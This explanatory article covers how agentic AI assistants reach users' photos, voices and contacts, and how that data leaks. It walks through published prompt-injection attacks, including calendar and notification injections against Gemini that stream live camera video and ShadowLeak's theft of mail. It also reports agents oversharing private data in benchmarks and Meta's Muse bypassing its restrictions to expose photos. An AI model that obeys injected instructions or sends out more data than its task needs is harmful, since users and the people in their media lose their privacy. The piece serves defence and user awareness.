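# Agentic assistants and the theft of a user's photos, voice recordings and contacts

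## How assistants come to hold photos, voices and contacts

An agentic assistant is an AI system that not only answers questions but also carries out tasks for a user by opening files, using apps or browsing. For example, it can open the user's mailbox, read an email, and write and send the reply, rather than just suggesting one as a chatbot would. To do this, it needs access to the user's files and accounts. For most people, these include personal media (photos, videos and voice recordings, including those of other people) and an address book with the names and numbers of people who appear in them.

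Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert whom CBS News interviewed for *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* in October 2026, would love the help of commercial agents but keeps them away from his email, bank details and health records. He worries both that someone could take advantage of an agent and that the agent could exceed its instructions. The first can lead to exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone the user did not choose to give it to. The second results in over-collection, in which the agent reads or shares more than the task needs, with no attacker involved.

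### Where assistants run and how they reach personal media

A browser assistant works inside a web browser, where it reads pages, clicks and fills in forms. It can use any account the user has left signed in, so it may have access to a cloud photo library or webmail address book from the start.

A desktop assistant runs on the user's own computer, where it opens folders, starts programs and often writes small programs to process large numbers of files. A phone assistant operates apps on the device that, for most people, holds their camera roll, voice memos and contacts. A cloud agent runs on the provider's machines, usually in a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software and set aside for one user. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Muse, a cloud agent, as a computer on Meta's servers that can control the user's email, calendar or health information.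 A cloud agent can keep working while the user's phone is off, but it has none of the user's files until the user uploads them or links an account.

These product categories overlap, since one product can be both an app on the phone and a machine in the cloud. For someone deciding what to allow, an assistant's route to the data matters more than its category. There are four routes.

System permissions are the ones people know best. The operating system asks whether an app may use the photos, contacts, microphone or certain folders, and the answer usually holds until the user changes it. Some permissions are much broader than others. Full Disk Access on a Mac, for example, lets an app read nearly all of a user's stored data, including mail and messages. Breadth matters because an assistant that can open a file can read all of it. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too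 Much*, a survey of privacy research on such agents, that a database normally has rules about who may read which rows, while a file usually has no access rules of its own.

A connector is a link that lets an assistant use an outside account, such as a cloud photo library or mailbox. The user approves it once on the account provider's screen, without sharing a password with the assistant, so changing the password does not close the link. The FBI warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) that an app keeps its access until the user revokes it in the account's security settings. The warning was about criminals' apps, which people approve by mistake and which can then read and send their email. A legitimate connector typically relies on the same kind of approval, so it too can stay open long after the user has forgotten about it.

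Assistants can also take in personal data through the screen, a route people tend to overlook. Many work by interpreting screenshots, which include anything visible at that moment, such as a row of thumbnails, a message preview or a video call in another window. An assistant can therefore capture an open photo without permission to access the photo library.

Unlike the other routes, a live microphone or camera creates new personal media instead of reading existing files. It also captures anyone else in the room, and most of those people will not have installed the assistant or agreed to its use.

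### Birthday photos for a grandmother

Take a very ordinary errand. A user's daughter has turned six, and the user asks an assistant to choose some nice photos from the party and send them to the girl's grandmother. The user types one sentence. The assistant then has to do roughly this:

1. It works out when the party was, by searching the calendar or the mailbox. A thread of messages with other parents is a likely place to look, so at this point it reads text that people other than the user wrote.
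2. It opens the photo library. The task needs perhaps ten pictures, but a search can take in hundreds, among them a snapshot of a passport or a rash that someone photographed for the doctor. Photo files usually also contain the time, and often the place, of the shot.
3. It looks at the candidates. In most products the model runs on the provider's servers, so the pictures leave the user's device here, well before anything goes to the grandmother.
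4. It decides which ones are nice. To compare them it may write short descriptions: six children at a table, back garden, girl in a yellow dress. Text made from media, such as captions, transcripts, face labels and locations, is derived data, and it can stay in the assistant's memory after the task is over.
5. It looks up the grandmother. The address book may list two of them, one with an old number. The assistant picks one, perhaps after reading earlier messages to see who usually gets the photos.
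6. It sends. It may attach the ten pictures to a message, or it may share a link to an album, and a link can open a good deal more than ten pictures.
7. It tells the user that the job is done, and may store a note about who "Grandma" is for next time.

The user made one decision, but the assistant had to make at least four more: where to look for the date, which photos to open, which grandmother to write to and how to send the message. A mistake in any of them can expose private data even without an attacker. The assistant also often has broader permissions than the errand requires, which Lahjouji and Colaco list among the reasons agents are harder to keep private than chatbots. A chatbot's provider could filter the final answer and be reasonably sure of catching any leak. With an agent, private data also passes through the searches it runs, the results it gets back, the details it hands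 to other tools, the notes it saves and any messages it exchanges with other agents. In the birthday errand, the final answer is something like "Done, I sent ten photos," which tells the user nothing about the passport.

### Prompt injection

An outsider can reach the assistant through the message thread in the first step. Prompt injection places instructions, as text, image or sound, in material the assistant reads, and the assistant obeys them as if they came from the user. Researchers often call this "indirect" prompt injection when the material comes from a third party. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as instructions in untrusted content that influence an agent beyond the authority granted to that content. For example, the assistant can use a message from another parent to learn that the party was on Saturday, but that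 message has no authority over where the assistant sends the photos.

A language model can't distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's as reliably as a person can, because of how it takes in text. The software around the model combines the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, the message thread and the web page into one long sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The model then predicts what should come next. Markers in the sequence can label the source of each part, and providers train their models to give the user's instructions more weight than a stranger's. But this weighting is a learned tendency, and the model has no strict barrier like the lock on a file.

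The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" a few years ago, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he complains that people confuse it with jailbreaking, in which someone tries to talk a model into misbehaving, and so dismiss it as merely embarrassing for the vendor. Prompt injection harms the user, who has typed nothing unusual.

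Pictures can carry an attack, as text can. In October 2025 the security team at Brave, a browser maker, reported an attack on Comet, a browser assistant from the company Perplexity. When the user gave Comet a screenshot and asked a question about it, the attack reached the email address on the user's account. Willison, who relayed the finding in *41 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, could not tell from Brave's post whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Photos are therefore a possible source of attack as well as data to protect, because an outsider may have prepared the pictures that other people send through a chat or a shared album.

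Willison thinks users should take very little comfort from a product that catches most of these attempts. Vendors advertise filters that stop 95% of attacks, but he writes that in web security 95% "is very much a failing grade." If a filter stops 95% of attempts, and attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who makes twenty has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. An attacker also doesn't need to single anyone out, since a message with a 1% success rate works ten thousand times when sent to a million mailboxes.

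In September 2025, The Economist took a milder line, suggesting that AI engineers learn from the Victorians, who overbuilt because they could not trust the quality of their iron. Willison mostly agreed but thought this was the wrong approach to security, because beams fail at random while attackers look for weak points. Extra layers of protection are worth having because they reduce the number of successful attacks, but a user still cannot treat an exposed photo library as safe.

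### The three conditions for theft

Willison's own answer was to stop asking whether the model will be fooled and to ask what happens when it is. In June 2025 he named a combination of three capabilities the "lethal trifecta." An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has all three:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered;
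- a way out, meaning some means of communicating with the outside that could transfer the data to the attacker.

The birthday errand meets all three conditions even though no one has been careless. The photo library and address book are private data, the message thread is untrusted content, and the assistant has a way to send data out because the user asked it to send something.

This kind of theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing, even if the model is easily fooled. Willison regards removing one as the only reliable defence and thinks the route by which data leaves is generally the easiest to remove. Vendors seem to agree. He lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others, and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing that route. Blocking all sending would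 also stop the grandmother from getting her photos, but the user could let the assistant send only to her saved address, or could name the date and the album so that it never has to open the message thread. Either change would break the combination, provided the assistant has no web browser open, because a browser supplies both untrusted content and a way to send data out.

A vendor can secure its own product, but Willison points out that users can still combine the three conditions of the lethal trifecta by mixing tools from different sources. A settings page full of connectors makes this easy, and many people do it. Someone might add a mail connector from one company, a photo connector from another and a browsing tool from a third, and no vendor would be in a position to notice the combination. The idea is still useful for classifying products. *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes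 ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced in July 2026.

The three conditions cover theft, but not every misuse of private data. Wang and colleagues tested a seller who controls only the text about its own product and never sees anything private. The assistant, GPT-5 (an old model by then), read that text, searched the user's own preferences for reasons to buy, and presented them as advice. Six language models played the users in three test environments, and acceptance of the seller's product rose in all 18 combinations. The average gain was 77.4 percentage points in one environment and 47.0 and 33.7 in the others. Real people may well be harder to persuade than simulated ones. Still, the seller benefited from private data that was never sent out, so blocking the assistant from sending data would not have prevented this misuse.

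### What stolen faces, voices and contacts are good for

Most advice about data theft deals with passwords. A user who learns that a password has leaked can change it, which makes the thief's copy worthless, but they can't change their face or voice. A recording that leaks this year will still sound like its owner in ten years, and the FBI warned in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) that a cloned voice can sound "nearly identical" to that of a known contact.

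Official figures on the resulting crimes are rough. In its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the FBI counted 22,364 complaints with some link to AI and losses of $893 million. Victims reported losing over $5 million to "distress" scams, the category in which a cloned voice imitates a loved one in trouble. AI-linked extortion accounted for 1,764 complaints and $2.9 million in losses. The FBI does not separate altered photos from other uses of AI in extortion, so 1,764 is only the nearest official number to a count of altered-photo cases. The much larger figure of more than 75,000 sextortion submissions covers threats over all kinds of intimate images, most of which may be genuine.

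These sums are small compared with the $632 million that people lost to AI-linked investment fraud. They are probably underestimates, since they include only cases that victims reported and realised involved AI. They also can't show a trend, because the FBI did not record AI as a category in earlier years.

The photos in these cases have mostly come from public sources. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes criminals who take pictures from social media and similar sources, alter them and demand a ransom from relatives, but it gives no number of cases. The Record reported that the FBI was already hearing in 2023 from people, including children, whose harmless photos had been made explicit. Criminals who stole a whole photo library through an assistant would also get pictures of people who have never posted any on social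 media.

In August 2026 the FBI warned that thieves were breaking into accounts and selling intimate pictures, often with the victim's name, date of birth and phone number. It said that harassment, sextortion and stalking followed. The thieves used older methods such as guessing passwords, and no assistant was involved. The consequences for the victim would be the same if thieves got the pictures through an assistant, and worse if they also got the victim's contacts.

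A user's photo library also contains pictures of other people. In a photo of six children at a birthday table, for example, five may be other people's children, whose parents agreed at most to a snapshot. Lahjouji and Colaco draw on contextual integrity, a privacy theory that judges a disclosure by who sends what to whom and under what expectations, rather than by whether the information was secret. By this standard, it is fine to send the party photo to a grandmother but not to send the same file to a stranger. A user who grants an assistant access to the library decides for everyone pictured, and the others cannot revoke that access.

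A stolen address book can harm people who appear in none of the user's photos. The FBI warned in May 2025 that criminals can use contact details they obtain to impersonate someone the next target trusts, and by December it was describing attempts to get victims' contact lists directly. An entry labelled "Grandma" gives a thief both a phone number and a family relationship. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses in 2025, about two fifths of the total, in 3,143 complaints. The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word to verify callers, and they can change the word after a leak.

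## Listing what an assistant can see and keep

Before deciding what an assistant may access, a user needs to know what it can already access. The simplest way to find out is to make a table with one row for each type of data and columns for how the assistant accesses it, where the model processes it, how long copies last and who else appears in it. Filling in the table takes no technical skill, but it takes some patience with settings pages.

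1. Write down the errand and what it strictly needs. The birthday errand needs about ten photos and one phone number.
2. Look up the assistant's access in the device's permission settings, in the assistant's list of connectors and in the security settings of every linked account. Record the widest access these allow, even where the errand needs far less.
3. Search the provider's privacy documents for where it processes the data and how long it keeps copies. If they give no answer, write "unknown" and plan as if the provider kept everything.
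4. List the other people in each row, by name if possible. After a leak, these are the people the user would have to warn.

The retention column is usually the hardest to fill in, because one photo can leave several copies behind. The original stays in the library, the provider may log the upload, and the assistant may keep a caption in its memory or in the chat history. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cloud model services that by default keep material in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and keep some stored conversations for longer. Those periods apply to developers who build on a model, and a consumer app may have different terms. A cloud agent also has a working copy on the provider's machine. Muse, for example, keeps the user's data in the same virtual machine as the agent, according to Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes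 safety and privacy* (2026).

Sharing a chat creates another copy of it. In October 2026, researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations with Muse, some of which included internal company documents, and Meta suspended the sharing feature (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). A shared conversation about birthday photos could reveal descriptions of the children even if it contained none of the pictures.

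The table below gives the inventory for the birthday errand. In this example, the user dictates the request to a phone assistant that has permission to use the whole photo library, the microphone and the address book. The assistant's model runs on the provider's servers.

| Data type | How the assistant reaches it | Where the model processes it | How long copies last | Who else appears in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
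| Photos | Permission for the whole library; the errand needs about ten pictures | Provider's servers, for every picture the assistant compares | Unknown; possibly 30 days or more in logs | Six children, some of their parents, and anyone in the other pictures that the search opens |
| Videos | Usually the same permission as photos; the errand needs none | Nowhere, unless the assistant opens one | No new copies, unless the assistant opens one | The same guests, with their voices |
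| Voice recordings | The voice memo app, if the assistant can operate it; the errand needs none | Nowhere, unless the assistant opens one | No new copies, unless the assistant opens one | Anyone the user has recorded, such as a doctor or a colleague |
| Live audio | Microphone, while the user dictates | The phone or the provider's servers, depending on the product | Unknown; the provider may keep the sound, the transcript or both | Anyone talking nearby |
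| Contacts | Permission for the whole address book; the errand needs one entry | Provider's servers, for the entries the assistant looks up | Unknown; a note about "Grandma" may stay in the assistant's memory | Both grandmothers, and everyone else in the address book |
| Derived data | The assistant writes it while working: captions, the party's date and place, the note about "Grandma" | Provider's servers | At least until the user deletes the note and the chat; possibly longer in logs | The six children in the captions |

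A first inventory of a real product will probably contain at least as many unknowns. The errand requires existing material from only two rows, photos and contacts, but the assistant can reach much more. Videos and voice recordings are the easiest to overlook because the request doesn't mention them.

### What screenshots add

The table covers only data that the assistant gets through permissions. Many phone assistants also work from screenshots. The phone sends a screenshot to the model, the model outputs a tap or some text to type, and the phone carries out that action and takes the next screenshot. An errand with thirty taps therefore produces about thirty screenshots.

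Developers like this method because it works in almost any app. All ten systems that Cen and colleagues list take screenshots, and four of them also read a structured description of the buttons and text on the screen.

Many of those thirty pictures would show more than the birthday errand needs. To find the conversation with the grandmother, the assistant may open a list of recent chats that shows a line from the latest message in each. In the photo library, thumbnails of the party pictures appear next to whatever the user photographed before and after them. A notification from the bank may arrive halfway through. The inventory therefore needs a seventh row, "anything else on the screen", and the people in that row could be almost anyone the user knows.

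Cen and colleagues measured how much the model provider, or anyone else with access to the stored screenshots, could learn from them without interfering with the assistant. They invented 50 people and gave each of them 25 private attributes, covering identifiers, social life, habits and preferences, health and money. Then they recorded agents' paths through 16 apps and inserted 2,960 pieces of this information into the screenshots where it would normally appear, such as in notifications, profile pages, chats and order records. Because they had planted every item, they could count how many a model recovered.

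The most successful extraction recovered 82.5% of what the researchers tested for. Models could also build profiles by combining clues that reveal little individually, which worked in roughly 60 to 70% of cases. For example, a pharmacy app's icon, a diet order and a regular Tuesday appointment might together suggest an illness that isn't named on any single screen.

These figures come from screenshots that the researchers deliberately filled with private details, so a user with less private information on screen would give away less. They also don't show that any provider builds such profiles. But anyone who holds the screenshots can get this information from them, including a thief who breaks into the logs.

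### Hiding parts of the screen

One remedy is to cover the irrelevant parts of a screenshot before it leaves the phone. When Cen and colleagues masked items that were private and unnecessary for the task, profiling success fell by up to 58%, but task performance also fell by about 8%.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate version in *CAPED*. In their example, which is close to the birthday errand, a user asks an assistant to send a beach photo to Bob, and the screenshots also reveal other contacts, message previews and neighbouring photos. CAPED is software designed to run on the phone, between the screen and the remote model, and it works in two stages.

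The first stage runs once per request. A small language model on the user's side of the system reads the request and lists what the task needs: the app, the person or thing involved, and what kind of thing that is. The software then replaces names with placeholders, so the remote model never receives a name such as "Bob".

The second stage runs for every screenshot. CAPED identifies the kind of screen and divides it into text, icons and images. On a settings page, it leaves everything visible. In a photo gallery, it covers all images except those that a local check matches to the request. On the most private kinds of screen, it covers text as well. If the assistant needs a hidden area to continue, CAPED can reveal it temporarily and log the disclosure.

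To test the protection, Shen and colleagues planted private details in 28 tasks and scored how much of this information an observer could infer from screenshots of the completed tasks. The score fell by about 65%, from 0.766 with ordinary screenshots to 0.268 with CAPED. Replacing only private text, such as names and phone numbers, lowered it only to 0.752. This matters for personal media because a tool that removes names from a screenshot still leaves the children's faces in it.

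The protection also made the assistant less capable. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks, it completed 77 without CAPED and 64 with it. That is a loss of about one in six of the tasks it could complete before, which is probably too many for most people to accept in an everyday product.

CAPED treats any screen it doesn't recognise as public, so an unfamiliar photo app might get no protection. It can't control what the provider does with the pictures the task needs, and Shen and colleagues did not consider prompt injection. CAPED is a research prototype that users can't install from an app store. They can get a small part of the benefit by silencing notifications and opening the right album before the assistant starts.

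### Oversharing without an attacker

Screenshots expose data to the provider, and an assistant can also send private data to the wrong person while doing an ordinary errand. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, June 2026) introduced AgentCIBench, a test of this kind of over-collection. The "CI" stands for contextual integrity, the privacy theory that Lahjouji and Colaco also use.

Fifteen agents received the contents of six apps, including a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and a shop. Each of the 117 scenarios contained an everyday request, a recipient, a list of items the agent had to include and a list of items it had to leave out. Including even one forbidden item counted as a leak. In one example, the user wants to send a colleague the office supplies list, and the agent includes personal items from the user's shopping.

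Twelve of the 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%. Goel and Gurevych sort the failures into three types, which the birthday errand can illustrate:

- **Visual co-location:** the agent includes something private because it sits next to what the task needs. The photo of a rash, taken the same afternoon, goes out with the photo of the cake.
- **Task-ambiguity overshare:** the request is vague, and the agent sends everything it finds. "Send Grandma the party photos" turns into all two hundred.
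- **Recipient misalignment:** the agent sends material to someone for whom it is inappropriate, although another person could properly receive it. Pictures of children in a paddling pool may be fine for a grandmother but not for a group chat with thirty parents.

Goel and Gurevych built the scenarios with a search program that favoured cases in which other agents completed the task and also leaked. The scenarios are therefore deliberately difficult. The researchers use the percentages to rank agents, and the average does not predict how often an assistant will overshare at home. The six apps did not include a photo library or voice recorder, so the evidence for personal media is indirect.

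In the main test, each agent read the apps' contents as text and wrote a single final message. Agents also leaked information when they had to operate the apps on screen. Switching an assistant from screenshots to text would therefore not stop the leaks, because the agent would still have to decide which facts are appropriate to share with the recipient.

The differences between agents are more informative than the average. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it should have in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked private data in 13.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so these scores are a poor guide to buying an assistant today. Still, an agent that completes errands well is not necessarily careful with private data, and Claude's result suggests that an agent can be useful without leaking in most scenarios.

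Goel and Gurevych also tried three lightweight fixes. In runs where agents attempted the task, the fixes lowered the leak rate by 33 to 36 percentage points, and the agents included more of the required information. An average agent from the main test would still leak in more than a third of its attempts after an improvement of that size.

A user can add the researchers' two lists to the inventory by writing beside each row what the recipient should and should not get. For the grandmother, that might be "up to ten photos from Saturday's party, no videos, no documents, nothing medical." This is also a better request to give the assistant than "some nice photos", because it leaves less to guess.

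### Giving companies too much

The unnecessary recipient can also be a company. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, studied what agents type into forms while ordering, booking and making appointments. Ordinary apps don't let researchers see this, so the team built ten Android apps that record every edit to a form, including text that the agent never submits. They counted three kinds of behaviour as privacy failures:

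- asking the user for permission to use personal data that the task does not need, such as an insurance number;
- giving a phone number or email address again to a box that the task does not require, such as a promotional sign-up;
- filling in an optional personal field, such as a date of birth, when the task can go ahead without it.

All three can happen in an errand that ends exactly as the user wanted, so a user who checks only the result would miss them. The third, an overeager helper's mistake of filling in a box because it is empty, was the most persistent across the five models in the study.

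The study used 300 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completion rate, 82.8%, but only 47.2% of its tasks were both complete and above the researchers' privacy threshold of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi K2.5 had the best average privacy score, 77.3%, but completed only 65.2% of tasks. A weak agent can have a misleadingly high average privacy score because it may fail before it reaches the form where it would have overshared. Tang and colleagues therefore put more weight on the combined measure, which Qwen 3.5 Plus led narrowly with 47.6%.

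The simulated user in these tests approved every permission request. The results therefore show what agents ask for, but not how they behave when a user refuses. Most of the tasks also involved forms, so the results provide more evidence about contact details than about photos or recordings.

In the test, the user could see, edit and delete any preference an agent saved for later. If a real assistant has a page for this, the user can read it to fill in part of the inventory's derived-data row. Without one, the user can ask the assistant what it remembers, but cannot tell whether the answer is complete.

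### What Meta's employees reported about Muse

These tests used invented people and controlled apps. Some evidence from actual use comes from Meta employees, who described problems with Muse in internal posts. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters article from November, drew on more than two dozen posts. Paul had already described several on September 8, the day Meta launched the assistant.

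One of the September posts closely resembles the birthday errand. Someone had asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. According to the post that Paul saw, the agent bypassed its safety restrictions and exposed the person's iCloud photos. Reuters did not report how many photos were involved or who could see them, so "exposed" could mean that the agent opened pictures outside the request, or that another person saw them, which would be much worse.

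Meta did not respond to Reuters' questions about that incident. Vishal Shah, its vice president of AI products, said the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure, but that nobody could promise it would never make a mistake. Meta also said users could choose which apps to connect, revoke access at any time and opt out of having their interactions used to train its models. Users can record the training opt-out in the retention column, but opting out does not by itself mean that Meta deletes the data.

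The November posts describe two different problems. In the first, Muse accessed messages that the user had not knowingly shared. It reminded an employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She called this "an extreme privacy violation" and wrote that she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Signal's encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but it can't hide the text from an app that is allowed to read the notification.

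In the second, Muse sent employees information that seemed to belong to someone else. One man who had been using it for fishing weather and tides also received two bank balances, although he had never shared an account or discussed banking with it. Others received messages about a childcare request they had not made or products they had not ordered. They worried that Muse was mixing up users' accounts.

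Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, called the examples "isolated incidents." He said that Muse could use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly granted, that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations (information the model had made up), and that Meta had already addressed them. The company gave a fuller answer to Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*. It said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, that Android users must turn on notification access, and that Mac users must approve accessibility and screen recording and then confirm the choice in settings.

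Staff posts like these are good evidence that an employee saw something unexpected and found it worrying, but much weaker evidence of how common the problem is. Many came from a group that Meta set up for reporting faults, where people have little reason to post when nothing goes wrong. Two dozen posts also can't establish a rate for an app with more than 10 million downloads, and the difference between the staff and public versions makes any estimate harder.

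The posts also can't establish what caused an incident, but outsiders can sometimes test possible causes. Reuters asked staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's social effects, to help it check whether Muse could read Signal messages. Muse could read them through notifications on an Android phone and through the accessibility and screenshot tools on an Apple laptop, in both cases bypassing the connector system that Meta tells users they control. The testers had asked Muse to read the messages and the employee had not, so the tests confirmed that Muse could access messages but didn't explain her reminder.

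Meta's account and the employee's may both be partly right. A person can approve notifications during setup without realising that this lets an assistant read private messages from every app that displays them. Accounts still differ on whether the permission was on by default, as the colleague wrote, or off until the user turned it on, as Meta said.

Paul could not establish whether the bank balances were real. Ma states that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but the explanation in the article comes from a member of Meta's AI team, who blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. If the balances were real, Muse passed one customer's data to another, and no permission setting on either customer's phone would have prevented it.

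The iCloud report has the weakest support of the three, since it rests on a single post, Reuters published no test of it, and Meta gave no specific explanation. It is still plausible, because agents in controlled tests also go beyond what a task needs. The Signal case shows that notification access belongs in the inventory row for "anything else on the screen", along with every app whose messages appear there.

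## Checking an assistant against published attacks

The incidents that Meta's employees reported had no known attacker. Separately, security researchers have publicly demonstrated attacks on assistants from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. A user can compare these demonstrations with the inventory to see which of its items an outsider has already reached in at least one product.

Researchers normally tell the vendor about a flaw before publishing it, so the vendor has often fixed it by the time of publication. The second column below gives the publication date, and the last column gives the status of the case afterwards. A "skill" is a file of instructions that a user adds to an assistant to teach it a task.

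| Product | Made public | Data reached | What the user had to do | Vendor's response | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Android, through calendar invitations and emails | August 2025 | Live camera, rough location, meeting titles, an email subject | Ask about meetings or mail, then thank Gemini | Google added confirmations, link checks and detection | Yes, before publication, but a later attack brought the live video back |
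| ChatGPT Deep Research with Gmail ("ShadowLeak") | September 2025 | A name and address | Connect Gmail and ask for research into the day's mail | OpenAI acknowledged the flaw | Yes, August 2025 |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Whole files | Let it read material that an attacker had prepared | Unknown | Not at publication |
| Gemini panel in Chrome | 2026 | Camera, microphone, screenshots, files on the computer | Install a malicious browser extension and open the panel | Google reproduced the flaw | Yes, January 2026 |
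| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, first case | May 2026 | Whole documents | Add a skill from the web, ask for a weekly recap and open the resulting message | None reported | No fix reported |
| Gemini on Android, through WhatsApp and other notifications | June 2026 | Live camera | Ask Gemini to read notifications, then answer "yes" to a question | Google improved its detection | Yes, November 2025 |
| Claude chat ("Memory Heist") | July 2026 | Name, home city and employer | Have Claude open a web page | Anthropic restricted which links Claude can follow | Yes |
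| Claude for Chrome, through another extension | July 2026 | Mail, the latest Google Doc, calendar | Have an extension installed that can act on claude.ai, and approve the task unless "Act without asking" is on | Anthropic closed the finders' reports | Not by 14 July 2026, and no later fix confirmed |
| Claude for Chrome ("PleaseFix") | August 2026 | Mail, a Google Drive, control of several accounts | Ask for a summary of the inbox | Unknown | Unknown |
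| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, second case | 2026 | Mail, files, chat history | Use a skill from the web to compare two documents | Microsoft developed a fix | Yes, August 2026 |
| Manus | October 2026 | Unknown | Receive an email; anything more is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Desktop, through its Dispatch feature | November 2026 | The ability to run programs on the user's computer | Have a malicious extension in a browser signed in to Claude | Anthropic is retiring Dispatch | The route closes when the feature goes |

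To check an assistant, a user can go through the table in this order:

1. Look for matching access before looking for a matching brand. Anyone who has connected a mailbox to an assistant should read the ChatGPT row, whichever company made the assistant.
2. Read what the user had to do, and consider how often that happens at home. Asking for a summary of the inbox is a daily habit for many people.
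3. If the product itself is in the table, compare the installed version and the vendor's security notices with the last column. Count "unknown" as "no".

Most of the finders sell security products, which gives them a reason to exaggerate how bad a flaw is, so their severity labels deserve some scepticism. The evidence that the flaws exist is much stronger, because in half of the rows the vendor later fixed the flaw.

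### Live camera and microphone

In the oldest case in the table, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, using only their own accounts. In one attack, the user asks Gemini about upcoming meetings and thanks it for the answer. Gemini then opens the video-calling app Zoom on the user's phone, which joins the attacker's meeting and streams the user live. The attacker needs to know only the user's email address.

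The attack exposed whatever was in front of the phone's camera at that moment, but neither it nor any of the other 13 attacks opened the photo library. The camera attack worked only on Android, where Gemini can launch other apps. This matters for the inventory because the attack used Zoom's camera permission. An assistant that can open other apps can use their permissions as well as its own, so denying it camera access may not keep it from using the camera. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of how such attacks unfold, classifies this one as spyware.

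The other data that left the researchers' phones was limited to the titles of six meetings, the subject of one email and a rough location worked out from the phone's internet address. Nassi and colleagues also describe a worm that would collect email contacts and send itself to them, but present it as something attackers could build from the email attack.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected instructions, and it says it had protected all users before the paper came out. In a statement printed in the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working against the real product.

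Nassi and colleagues estimated that suitable defences could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Or Yair, one of the three, then looked for a way past the defences Google had chosen. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports the result. It comes from SafeBreach, which employs Yair and sells security products.

Google's fix worked against Yair's earlier method, which failed every time he tried it. He then found a method that started from a notification instead of a calendar entry. The notification could come from any app that can put a message on the phone's screen, including WhatsApp, Signal, Slack and text messaging. The user had to ask Gemini to read out the notifications and then say "yes" to a question that sounded harmless. Zoom again streamed live video. Yair also got Gemini to store a false fact in its long-term memory and to schedule a task that would read the user's recent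 messages every evening at eight. In that last demonstration, SafeBreach describes only Gemini receiving the messages.

SafeBreach reported all this to Google on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google wrote its statement for the first paper. On 14 November, Google confirmed that an improved content classifier, software that screens text for injected instructions, now stopped the attacks. SafeBreach published its findings in June 2026, half a year after Google had dealt with the WhatsApp flaw. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* adds that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in real attacks.

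The second Gemini attack got past a confirmation. Google had made Gemini check that the user agreed before it acted, and the user said "yes" without knowing what that would permit. A confirmation protects people only if they can tell what they are confirming, which is hard when an assistant is talking to them in a car. The two cases also show that the entry point matters little. Calendar invitations and WhatsApp messages can both carry an attack because other people write them and Gemini reads them.

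Fewer published attacks target sound. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the clearest example in the Gemini panel built into the Chrome browser. A malicious browser extension with ordinary permissions could take over the panel as soon as the user opened it. The extension could then start the camera and microphone without asking, take screenshots of secure websites in open tabs, and access files and folders on the computer. Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google in October 2025, and Google issued a fix in early January 2026.

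This case involves more kinds of personal media at once than any other in the table. The extension took over the software around the language model, and that software already had permission to access all of the media, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have helped. Palo Alto Networks sells a rival browser, which the article about the flaw advertises as protection against this type of attack, but Google's engineers reproduced the problem before fixing it.

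### Mail, memory and contacts

Most demonstrated attacks steal text. Radware's *ShadowLeak* is a good one to start with because it requires almost nothing of the user. It targets Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report, and which a user can connect to Gmail. The user asks for research into the day's emails, one of which comes from the attacker and leads Deep Research to find a full name and address in another message, from a personnel department, and send them to the attacker's server. After some failed attempts, the researchers found a version that worked every time they repeated it.

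Radware calls this "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click on anything or even open the attacker's email. The victim only has to use the feature as intended, by connecting a mailbox and asking a question about it. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or a company's network would have had nothing to detect. The user saw no sign of the theft on the screen.

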